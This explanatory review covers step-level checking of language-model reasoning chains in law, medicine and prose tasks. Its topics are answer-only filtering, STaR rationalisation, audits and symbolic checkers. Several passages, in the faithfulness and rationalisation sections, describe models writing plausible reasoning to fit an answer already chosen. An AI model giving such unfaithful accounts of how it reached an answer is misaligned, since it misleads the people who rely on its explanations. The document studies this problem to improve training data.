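# Step-level verification of language-model reasoning in tasks that code and logic engines cannot check

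## What is step-level verification, and what counts as a correct step?

Step-level verification means judging each step of a language model's written reasoning instead of only its final answer. It matters for training because developers now train many models on reasoning that other models wrote, and training on a text pushes a model to reproduce the text's mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a calculator, compiler or proof checker can do much of the judging. In law, medicine and questions that draw on several documents, most steps are ordinary sentences, so such programs can judge far less of the reasoning.

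A reasoning chain is the text that a model writes between the question and the answer. Papers also call it a chain of thought, a rationale or a trace. A step is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a paragraph, that someone can judge given the question and the earlier steps. Suppose the question is whether the author of *Frankenstein* was alive when the Eiffel Tower opened, and a model writes:

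1. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*.
2. She died in 1822.
3. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.
4. So she was not alive when it opened, and the answer is no.

The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong. Her husband, the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley, died in 1822. She lived until 1851.

### How models come to train on such chains

Good step-by-step reasoning by human experts is scarce, so developers use synthetic reasoning data, which models write. They usually sample reasoning chains, filter them and train on what remains. *MatVerse* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a model for materials science. When a question has a reference answer, a strong "teacher" model tries to solve the problem without seeing that answer. A rule-based program then extracts the teacher's final answer and compares it with the reference. The chain goes into the training set if the two match; otherwise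 the teacher tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

This rule, called answer-only filtering, keeps a chain whenever its final answer matches the reference. A false positive is a chain that the rule keeps even though at least one of its steps is wrong, such as the Shelley chain. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from algebra. Asked to solve 2x + 4 = 10, a model reaches the correct answer, x = 3, through nonsensical reasoning. It writes that x must be half of 10, which is 5, and then that 5 − 2 = 3.

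Zhu and colleagues also use two other procedures. When they have a reliable answer but no reasoning, they show the teacher the answer and ask for steps that lead to it. When they have no reference answer, they have the teacher solve the problem ten times, keep the problem if at least six solutions agree, and use one of the agreeing solutions as the training example. They don't describe judging individual steps in either procedure.

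Training itself comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate given texts. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the target text as $y = [r; a]$, a chain $r$ followed by an answer $a$. For each question $x$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or a piece of one). The sum runs over the whole text, chain included, so the model gets the same kind of push towards "1822" as towards "no". In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own chains, something scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. If the score depends only on the answer, RL can strengthen the model's own bad steps in the same way that SFT passes on a teacher's. Many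 developers run SFT first and RL afterwards.

The score can come from a simple answer check or from another model. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole chain and is trained on chains with right and wrong answers. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step and is trained on step labels. Xiao and Zhu suggest combining the step scores into one score for the chain by taking either the lowest, on the view that one bad step breaks the argument, or the average. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess a step or an answer, without special training. An ORM could easily give the Shelley chain a high score because its final answer is right. A PRM, or an LLM judge working step by step, would at least have to assess step 2.

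### Three tests for a step

Here is a second bad chain for the same question:

1. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*.
2. She was English.
3. The Eiffel Tower is in France.
4. So she was not alive when it opened, and the answer is no.

A reasoning chain can contain only true facts and reach the right answer even though its conclusion doesn't follow from those facts. A reader can catch a false fact with an encyclopedia, but has to think through the argument to catch an invalid inference. A verifier that is good at one of these tasks may be poor at the other, so it helps to test them separately.

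The usual tests come from Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the paper behind the REVEAL benchmark. Relevance is whether the step bears on the question. Attribution, or support from a source, applies to a step that brings in a fact from outside. Logical support applies to a step that draws an inference, and asks whether the inference follows from the question and the earlier steps. Some sentences do both jobs and need both verdicts. Applied to the steps that matter in the two chains, the tests give:

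| Step | Relevant? | Supported by a source? | Follows from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain: "She died in 1822" | Yes | No, a biography contradicts it | Not an inference |
| First chain: "So she was not alive" | Yes | No new fact | Yes |
| Second chain: "She was English" | No | Yes | Not an inference |
| Second chain: "So she was not alive" | Yes | No new fact | No |

The second row says "yes" even though the conclusion rests on a false date, because the logical test assumes that the stated facts are true. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a chain that overstates the population of Texas and concludes that Texas has more people than California. The conclusion follows from the two stated numbers, and the wrong number counts against the step that introduced it. They adopted this rule partly because comparing a sentence with a source and following an argument are different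 kinds of work, and people do better at one at a time.

Two more of their rules affect the error count. An irrelevant step does not by itself make a chain incorrect, so the second chain fails at step 4 rather than at step 2 or 3. Once a logical step fails, the logical steps after it get no verdict because they no longer have a sound argument to build on.

Support from a source is also not quite the same as truth. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps for which their retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs gave no support, and found that 21 were factually correct. Sometimes the search had found the wrong paragraph, but more often the right one needed some extra knowledge to connect it to the step. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) deliberately assess only support in *GRACE*, a benchmark of reading and deduction tasks. The documents come with the question, and a step passes only if they state each of its claims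 or the claims follow from them. Under that rule, "she died in 1851" fails if the documents leave out her death, even though it is true. Their scheme also has a "Confusion" category for information attached to the wrong person or thing, which would fit the 1822 error well if the documents covered both Shelleys.

### True, useful and faithful steps

A step can be true, help the model reach the answer, or reflect the computation that produced the answer. These are separate properties, but discussions of reasoning chains often conflate them.

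Usefulness has a fairly precise definition. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stop a chain just before a step, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it arrives at a chosen answer. They do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the success rate from the text $s$ so far and $Q(s, a)$ is the success rate once step $a$ has joined it. The chosen answer can be the correct one or simply the one that the model originally gave. Most of their experiments use small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with 50 completions at each point. In one geometry solution, two steps both begin with the thought that there may be an error somewhere. One of them left the probability of the final answer where it was. The other, which led to a misplaced sign, raised it from about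 52% to about 94%.

A true step has no advantage if the model would have reached the answer anyway. A false step such as "She died in 1822" could well push an undecided model towards the right answer, as would any other year before 1889. In the human-labelled part of *GRACE*, which covers prose tasks, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step still end in the correct answer. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which LLM judges had disagreed, so this is not an estimate for ordinary model output, but it does show that whether a step is true and whether it helps can differ outside mathematics.

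Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, find that "faithful" is used in two senses. In the more common sense, a faithful step is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which overlaps with the tests above. In the other, a faithful step accurately represents the model's internal reasoning. Only this second sense is separate from correctness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs its judges that a chain with wrong steps can be faithful if the flawed reasoning is genuine, and that a chain with correct steps can be unfaithful if the model settled on its answer first and wrote the explanation afterwards.

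If the model mixed up the two Shelleys and worked from the wrong date, step 2 is false but faithful. If it already had the answer "no" and filled in a plausible year to justify it, step 2 is false and unfaithful. The text is the same in both cases. The materials-science chains that a teacher wrote after seeing the answer are clearly unfaithful, since the answer cannot have come from the steps. More generally, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between its overall measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right.

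A step-level verifier works only from text, which includes the question, the reasoning chain and perhaps some source documents. It can use these to assess whether a step is true and whether it follows, but it has no access to the model's computation. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) uses an annotation scheme that includes the label "uncertain" for steps whose faithfulness cannot be determined from the text.

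The text of a step gives only a weak indication of whether the step is useful. Du and colleagues trained models to identify the rare steps that substantially changed the probability of the final answer. These models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers and only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. Chance on this measure is about 0.02, and measurement noise limits scores to roughly 0.5 to 0.6. These results are for mathematics, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers in prose, but the difficulty should carry over because a step's effect depends on the model as well as on the words. A small test on moral judgements about everyday situations is consistent with this. When the prompt contained a hint at the answer, only 15% of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses had any step that clearly affected the outcome, compared with 58% without the hint.

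This limit is probably less serious for synthetic training data. A model that learns by imitation also gets only the text, so whether the written argument is valid matters more than what the teacher was actually computing. The limit matters much more to someone who wants to use the chain to find out why a model gave an answer.

### Where a step begins and ends

A solution might contain the line 2(y + 2) + y = 10 followed by the line 3y + 4 = 10. Each line is one claim, and we can use arithmetic to check whether the second follows from the first. In fluent prose, the first Shelley chain might become a single sentence: "Mary Shelley, who died in 1822, wrote *Frankenstein* and so never saw the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889." This sentence contains three factual claims and an inference, so labeling it "incorrect" would be accurate but not very informative, because the label wouldn't identify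 which part is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues avoid this problem by using chains in which each step is a standalone sentence, and they note that freer prose may need an extra stage to extract the separate claims.

*TRACES* (2026) reviews ways of dividing a reasoning chain into steps, from single tokens to whole paragraphs, and finds no consensus. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work divides chains at blank lines. This can break up a list of cases or a mathematical derivation that runs over several lines. A language model can divide the chain instead, but then the boundaries change from one run to the next, and the model sometimes alters the text as it copies it. The instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026) offer a sensible compromise, which is to keep the chain's own numbering or paragraphs where it has them and otherwise make each step one inference.

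Splitting a reasoning chain into smaller steps makes each step more likely to contain only one kind of mental process, but it also leaves more steps to label. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) classified the paragraphs of reasoning chains by mental process and found that 82.2% contained exactly one kind. In a sample of 100 chains, splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised that share from 73.2% to 89.0% and the average number of units to label per chain from 111.7 to 182.3. The choice of unit also affects reported error rates. If a five-sentence paragraph contains one false clause, the error rate is 100% when the paragraph counts as one step and 20% when each sentence does, so comparing the percentage of wrong steps means little across papers that split chains differently.

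Even when the step boundaries are fixed, people disagree about the labels. In REVEAL, agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.49 for support from a source and 0.46 for logic. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label chosen by three or more of the five annotators. Often they disagreed because they were unsure how much general knowledge to bring to a step. Judgements about what a chain needs to spell out are even less consistent. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the step "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators marked as necessary in one project and unnecessary in another.

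Pham and colleagues got much better agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on whether a step is supported (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their annotators had the relevant documents, had trained on the error categories, and could set aside unsuitable chains before labelling. The two projects differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but annotators presumably disagree less about which source to trust when they all have the same few pages to check against.

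## Why does keeping only right answers let flawed reasoning through?

An answer check can catch a bad step only if the step changes the answer. In a long addition it nearly always does, because one wrong carry makes the total wrong. The bad step in the Shelley chain leaves the answer unchanged. Many prose questions are similar, with several sentences of argument leading to an answer that is just a word or a letter.

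### STaR and reasoning written backwards

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early training method around this filter. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples. Their method is a loop:

1. The model writes a chain and an answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the chains whose answers match the reference answers.
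3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the kept chains.
4. The new model goes back to step 1, until accuracy stops rising.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, the method raised accuracy to 68.8%, from 36.6% with worked examples alone, although nobody checked the reasoning. The method assumes that chains with right answers are better than chains with wrong ones. This is probably true on average, but a chain can be better than the rejected ones and still be flawed.

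In the basic loop, the model learns nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added "rationalisation". They put the right answer in the prompt, asked the model for reasoning that leads to it, and removed the answer from the prompt before training, so that the model seemed to have found it unaided. This raised accuracy to 72.5%. They also point out that the loop approximates RL that rewards only answers.

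The loop seemed to improve the reasoning somewhat. When both versions of the model answered correctly, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's chain above the untrained model's. But Zelikman and colleagues also collected right answers with poor reasoning, which illustrate what the filter misses.

### How a flawed chain reaches the right answer

A model can reach the right answer by guessing. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30%. A guess is hard to recognise because the model writes a chain of reasoning whether or not it guessed. In one CommonsenseQA question, a squirrel runs to its home, and the model is asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that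 the answer is therefore "tree".

A model can also do much better than chance without using the evidence in the question. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning chains, tests this by altering clinical details in the question. One edit changed "acute" to "chronic", but the chain still said "acute". In about 73% of the edits meant to destroy the evidence, the chain did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Perhaps the models remembered the question, or matched a few prominent words to a diagnosis.

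**Errors that cancel.** *TRUST* (2026) gives a constructed example with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. The patient has high blood pressure and diabetes, worth one point each, so the score is 2 and the recommendation is an anticoagulant. A flawed chain of reasoning makes four errors but still reaches a score of 2. The same errors might give a wrong score for a patient with other risk factors. The example shows that errors can cancel, but not how often they do.

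**A false premise can leave the conclusion unchanged**, as in the Shelley case. In medical multiple-choice questions, the false premise is usually what *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls a false exclusion. A chain might rule out a disease because the patient lacks a symptom that many people with the disease also lack. If that disease was a wrong option anyway, the error doesn't change the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model confuses impaired diluting ability with impaired concentrating ability while discussing option C, and then correctly chooses D.

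When the STaR model was asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text, it restated the question and answered "meeting", skipping the inference between them. A fact-checker would find nothing false in this reasoning because it contains hardly anything to check. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of flaw, where steps are missing or redundant, from flaws inside a step.

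When a model writes its reasoning to fit an answer it has already seen, checking the final answer filters out almost no flawed reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from a model that had seen hints during training. In the question, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the reference answer, oddly, is "train station". The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, and therefore the answer is train station.

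Ling and colleagues tested whether knowing the answer helps a model reason better, and found no consistent gain across four recent models. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models were no better at spotting bad steps when they knew the answer. Automatic scores for the quality of their own reasoning chains rose for all four models on one reading-comprehension dataset, but showed no consistent change on two other language datasets. This suggests that knowing the answer doesn't reliably improve reasoning chains, though it doesn't show that it makes them worse.

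### How many flawed chains get through

A small calculation shows how much depends on the form of the answer. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains are sound and that sound chains match the reference answer 95% of the time (the rest meet a faulty answer key, or slip when stating the answer). The other 40% are flawed and match it with probability $g$. Out of every 100 chains the filter then keeps 57 sound ones and $40g$ flawed ones, so the false-positive share of the kept data is

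$$\frac{0.4g}{0.57 + 0.4g}.$$

| Type of question | $g$ | False positives among kept chains |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer, rarely right by luck | 0.02 | 1% |
| Ten options | 0.1 | 7% |
| Five options | 0.2 | 12% |
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 26% |
| Yes or no, most errors harmless to the answer | 0.89 | 38% |

Keeping only right answers lets flawed reasoning through most often in prose tasks with few answer options. Zelikman and colleagues report that settings with a high chance of guessing right, such as binary decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they leave how to filter out bad reasoning in those settings as an open problem.

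The last row comes from the running example. Suppose a model knows that Mary Shelley was born in 1797 and published *Frankenstein* in 1818, but doesn't know when she died, so it picks a year at random from 1818 to 1897. Of those 80 years, 71 fall before 1889, when the Eiffel Tower opened. The model would confidently state a date that is almost certainly wrong, yet give the correct answer, "no", about 89% of the time. So $g$ is far above one half, even though the question has only two possible answers. At $g$ = 0.95 the filter would discard sound and flawed chains at the same rate, and the kept data would have the same share of flawed chains as the unfiltered data.

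An uneven mix of answers can have a similar effect. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. In the 22 cases they evaluated, a program that always answers "violation" would be right 77% of the time. If flawed chains simply answered "violation" that often, the formula would give 35% false positives.

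Letting the teacher retry until it gets the right answer makes this problem worse. If the teacher can only guess at a five-option question, it has a 20% chance of being right on one try, but an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries. The hardest questions are then the most likely to enter the training set with reasoning that reached the right answer by luck.

The formula treats $g$ as a single number, but it varies with the error. A wrong date, for example, may change the answer to one question but not to another. The low values for free-form answers also apply only to flaws that amount to guessing. If the flaw is a false aside in an otherwise good argument, the model can still reach the right free-form answer as easily as the right multiple-choice letter.

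### Audits of legal reasoning

The share of right-answer chains that step checks reject hints at how often flawed reasoning reaches a right answer, but it depends on the checker. In the Verified Self-Improvement study, that share was 34%. Audits with human experts are more informative but more expensive, so most are small or have a language model do part of the work.

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 175 multiple-choice questions about US civil procedure, taken from a study guide for law students. Each question came with the relevant rules, so the models didn't need to recall them. The models wrote out their reasoning, and a system based on GPT-4o checked each premise for misreadings of the law or the facts, irrelevant material and fabrications. Mishra and colleagues then compared ordinary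 accuracy with the share of reasoning chains that had the right answer and no flagged error. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer, no error flagged | Share of right answers with a flagged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 13.1% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.1% | 13.7% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.7% | 21.7% | 48% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.5% | 41.7% | 42% |
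| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 44.5% | 40% |

The average drop is about 27 percentage points. For the two strongest models, right conclusions drawn from false premises were the most common kind of flawed conclusion, more common than any kind of wrong conclusion.

These figures are probably too high, though. Human annotators also checked 120 chains, from four of the models on the same 30 questions, and found an average drop of only about 12 points. For GPT-4-turbo, accuracy was 60% and the stricter score was 50%. The choice of questions could explain some of the difference between the automatic and human results, but false alarms would also explain a good deal of it. When Mishra and colleagues compared the automatic system with the annotators, it passed between 86% and 94% of the sound premises, depending on the model. If it passes 90% of sound premises and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly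 flag at least one premise in about 41% of sound five-premise chains. It also counts irrelevant premises as errors, which the REVEAL rules from the first section would not.

It can be hard to tell whether a reasoning step is flawed, as an example from Mishra and colleagues shows. Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans to leave, which makes her legally domiciled in Colorado. A reasoning chain reached that answer after calling her intentions "somewhat ambiguous", and the system flagged this as a misinterpretation. Yet Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous when they introduce the case.

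Raina and colleagues provide newer evidence on a much stronger model, but they rated the quality of its reasoning instead of counting wrong steps. Three law students compared GPT-5.4's analyses with the court's own. With a plain prompt, the analyses scored 3.95 out of 5 for comprehensiveness, and 82% of the predictions were right. When the prompt set out the steps a legal expert would follow, comprehensiveness rose to 4.45 and accuracy fell to 77%, a difference of one case. That is too few cases to show that better reasoning lowers accuracy, but someone who saw only the accuracy figures wouldn't know that the second set of analyses was better.

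Where a legal task has a fixed structure, a grader can mark the steps as well as the answer. In one task from *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on environmental law enforcement, a model must classify the industry, decide whether there was a violation, find the legal basis and state the penalty. Each step has its own reference answer, and a response with the right penalty still fails if any required step is missing or wrong. This prevents most of the ways described above that flawed reasoning can pass, but someone must first write the correct intermediate answers, and the method assumes that only one path is acceptable.

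### Audits in medicine

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, gave GPT-4 with vision 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nine physicians, each covering one specialty, assessed how the model had read the image, what medical knowledge it had recalled and how it had reasoned. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did without looking anything up. In 35.5% of those right answers, at least one part of the explanation was flawed.

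Most of the flaws concerned the image, which text-only tasks don't have. Among right answers, 27.2% had errors in reading the image, 12.4% in reasoning and 8.9% in medical knowledge. The reasoning and knowledge figures are the better guide to text-only tasks, but they may be undercounts. Only one physician assessed each question, and physicians who did better on the quiz themselves tended to find more flaws. Differences in difficulty between specialties could explain this, but weaker reviewers may well have missed some flaws.

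Flawed reasoning can reach right answers even when there are no answer options to choose from. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, turned medical exam questions into free-response ones and reviewed 100 of GPT-4's explanations. They found false logic in 18% of the explanations with right answers and 65% of those with wrong ones. A right answer is therefore evidence of better reasoning, but not very strong evidence. On the full test, GPT-4 was right 72% to 78% of the time with the prompts that imitated doctors' reasoning. If the rates from the 100 explanations held there, explanations with false logic would have reached the right diagnosis somewhere between 40% and 50% of the time. That is far more often than a random guess at a diagnosis, which would hardly ever be right, so the 0.02 in the table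 above is far too optimistic for this kind of free-form question.

The gap was much wider in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (2025), which tested models on data from real patients with possible rheumatoid arthritis. The best model predicted the disease correctly about 95% of the time, but medical experts judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. If both figures cover the same patients, keeping only the right answers would have removed about 5% of the cases and lowered the share of incorrect reasoning to about 66% at best.

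Other evaluations do not examine the reasoning behind correct answers. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 answered 93 of 100 exam questions correctly, and their error analysis covers the seven it got wrong. A reviewer of a later comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 asked whether correct diagnoses rested on correct reasoning. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* calls this "an excellent point" and cites the study's limited scope.

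Jiang and colleagues did the most thorough audit of reasoning chains from a model trained on filtered data. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two chains for each of 10,178 medical exam questions. The researchers kept the chains with right answers. When the teacher could not produce enough of these, they showed it the answer and asked it to reason towards that answer, as in rationalisation. Chains produced this way made up 4.3% of the data. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on this data.

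The training raised accuracy on new questions from 72.9% to 76.3%, and from 74.7% to 84.1% with majority voting over 64 chains. But the share of steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, according to an LLM judge (Kimi-K2.6) instructed to ignore tone and fluency.

The error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions where the chains from before and after training both reached the right answer, so the model's remaining wrong answers don't explain the increase. If the trained model were used as the next teacher, the same filter would keep these chains. Retraining without the rationalised examples, which were about 4% of the data, cut the average rise per question from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a subset of 500 questions, so they seem to have caused about a quarter of the rise.

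The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because a language model applied most of the labels. Two clinical experts independently labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. Both found that the error rate rose by about 13 points, from roughly 23% to 36%. But they found errors in only 4% and 8% of the teacher's steps, while the language-model judge found errors in 17.3% of a larger sample. The increase therefore looks real, but the judge is probably too strict, which would make its error rates too high. These rates are shares of steps, so they can't be compared directly with the 35.5% in the GPT-4 study, which is a share of explanations.

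The pattern was weaker or absent elsewhere. The step error rate rose only from 6.7% to 11.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell slightly on a set of science exam questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the risk is greatest when a short answer gives little evidence about the quality of a long explanation and the model can imitate an expert's style but lacks some of the expert's knowledge. That fits the STaR results, where a wrong step in an addition nearly always led to a wrong sum. A low rate of false positives in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same filter will work in medicine.

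### Questions without a single right answer

This section has so far assumed that the reference answer is correct and unique, but neither is certain in law or medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined the answer keys of 612 medical questions. It flagged some keys as wrong or outdated, and others because the question was ambiguous or a different option was equally defensible. After a second reviewer tried to defend each published key, 125 flags remained. No doctors checked the flags, and the rate of flawed keys is surely lower for ordinary questions, because on most of the audited ones leading models had disagreed or all twelve tested models had failed.

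If the answer key is wrong, the filter rejects every chain that reasons correctly to the true answer and keeps those whose mistakes lead to the key's answer. If two answers are equally defensible, the filter rejects good reasoning for the one not in the key. Raina and colleagues make a related point about court cases, where a prediction can differ from the ruling because the case is ambiguous.

Much professional work has no answer key. Jin and colleagues note that clinicians routinely see patients without a list of options to choose from. Several diagnoses may be possible, and clinicians need to give the evidence for and against each. Models seem to do worse at this than at naming the final diagnosis. According to epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), a summary of a study in *JAMA Network Open*, 21 models did relatively well on final diagnosis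 and management but consistently struggled with differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

When there is no answer key, developers can use the model's own majority answer instead, as the materials-science project in the first section did and as Zelikman and colleagues suggested in 2022. This method needs answers short enough to compare, and it lets through any misconception that most of the reasoning chains share. It doesn't help with a legal memo or a treatment plan, because two good responses may have hardly a sentence in common and there is no final answer for a program to match.

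## How much natural-language reasoning can code and logic engines check?

A symbolic checker, which is a program that decides correctness by fixed rules, could still check the reasoning in a legal memo or a treatment plan if someone turned the sentences into formulas. For example, a computer algebra system can confirm that 5 − 2 = 3. A constraint solver such as Z3 can check whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, and a theorem prover such as Lean accepts a proof only if every line follows by its rules.

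When a checker accepts an argument, the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true. A language model's verdict doesn't guarantee this. But the checker's guarantee covers only the formulas, so the premises could still be false, and the formulas could mean something different from the original sentences.

### Following one step through a solver

Autoformalisation means translating prose into a formal language so that a symbolic checker can test it. A language model usually does the translating. For example, it might translate the conclusion of the first Shelley chain, "So she was not alive when it opened".

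1. Find the conclusion and its premises. Earlier steps give two premises, that Mary Shelley died in 1822 and that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. The argument also needs a premise that hardly anyone would bother to write, which is that people are not alive after the year they die.
2. Translate the premises into formulas:

$$\text{died}(\text{Shelley}) = 1822, \qquad \text{opened}(\text{Tower}) = 1889,$$

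$$\text{for every person } p \text{ and year } y:\ \text{alive}(p, y) \rightarrow y \le \text{died}(p).$$

   The conclusion becomes "not alive(Shelley, opened(Tower))".

3. Run the solver. To test whether a conclusion $q$ follows from premises $\Phi$, it adds the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a solution:

$$\Phi \models q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Phi \cup \{\neg q\} \ \text{has no solution}.$$

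   If she was alive in 1889, the last premise requires 1889 ≤ 1822. That is false, so there is no solution.

4. Read the verdict. Here the conclusion follows. In other cases the premises might contradict the conclusion or leave it open, or the problem might be too hard for the solver to decide.

The solver has confirmed that 1822 is before 1889, but the formulas give it no way to check when Mary Shelley died. Changing 1822 to the correct year, 1851, gives the same verdict. The solver could detect the false date only if someone also gave it a source with the correct one, because the two dates would contradict each other.

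The solver does better on the second Shelley chain, which argues that she was English and the tower is in France. Those facts don't rule out her being alive in 1889, so the solver leaves the conclusion undecided. A logic engine therefore flags this chain, even though its facts are all true, but passes the one with the false date.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to check prose. If a step neither follows from what the system has accepted nor contradicts it, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, the documents or common sense, and the solver tries again. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to be checked is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then follows. A step fails if it contradicts something already accepted,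 or if the system can't translate it or find suitable premises to support it.

A solver would accept a false premise, such as "the sky is purple", so Feng and colleagues have an LLM judge assess the premises. If a reasoning step gave the wrong year in "She died in 1822", the translating model could propose that sentence as a premise, and the LLM judge would have to detect the error.

### From whole problems to single steps

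In two early systems from 2023, Logic-LM (Pan and colleagues) and LINC (Olausson and colleagues), a language model translates the full problem into formal logic, and a solver or prover works out the answer. Because this replaces the model's own reasoning, these systems don't check whether a reasoning chain is sound. They are also fragile, because a single translation error can ruin the whole attempt, as Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SymStep*.

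In SymStep, the model makes one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat". A program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person and attribute. If a claim conflicts with the grid, the program reports the contradiction and the model revises. Otherwise the program records the claim, crosses out the values it rules out, and fills in any cell that has only one value left. A variant, SymStep+G, also shows the model which undecided cell has the fewest options.

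The model may write only in a format the program can read, so there is no share of untranslatable steps to measure. But the task has to fit that format. Usmanova and colleagues' main tests cover 84 problems, mostly logic puzzles, with some scheduling, arithmetic and finance. On 35 puzzles from a public benchmark, Claude Haiku solved 34 with SymStep+G and none with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Zero is suspiciously low, since some of these puzzles involve only two houses. Usmanova and colleagues found that their answer parser had misread Claude Sonnet's longer answers, so scoring errors may explain part of the gap for Haiku too.

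The test closest to legal prose used 15 problems from the US law school admission test. SymStep got all 15 right, but so did Haiku when it answered directly. On 35 algebra problems, the format lowered accuracy from 89% to 66%, but adding the hints brought it back to 89%.

The hints seem to matter more than the checks. On six puzzles, each run three times, hints alone gave 100% accuracy and checks alone gave 72%. Without hints, the model usually got stuck rather than contradicting itself. The checks are also weaker than the solver test above, because they show only that a claim is consistent with earlier accepted claims. The model could guess that Alice has the cat, without any supporting clue, and the program would accept the guess until something conflicted with it.

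Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, test whether each step actually follows, and they allow more ordinary language. The model writes each step in three parts: the facts it uses, an explanation that supplies any background knowledge, and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas, and Z3 runs the refutation test. The step then gets a score,

$$\text{score} = \lambda R_{\text{fidelity}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{verify}},$$

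where $\lambda$ sets the weight of each part. $R_{\text{fidelity}}$ is 1 if the premises come from the problem or are acceptable common knowledge, and if they don't contradict each other. $R_{\text{verify}}$ is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation stays malformed. An undecided step gets partial credit, since it may be correct but too hard for the solver. If the score is below 0.8, the model rewrites the step using the solver's feedback. After two failed attempts the system keeps the best version, so unverified steps can remain.

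Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets, including artificial logic problems, science questions and SARA, a set of tax-law problems. With ordinary generation, the average share of steps that passed the solver ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. With LogicTrack, the range was 45% to 81%. On the tax problems, GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 67% to 89%, but Gemini's fell from 45% to 32%.

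These figures come closest to measuring the share of steps that can be formalised, but they are only a lower bound, because a step that the system translated correctly and then found invalid also counts as unverified. Part of the improvement is also to be expected, since the same solver and translator guided the rewriting and measured the result. Final-answer accuracy is a more independent measure. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 71% to 78%, and the other six models gained between 0.2 and 4.3 points.

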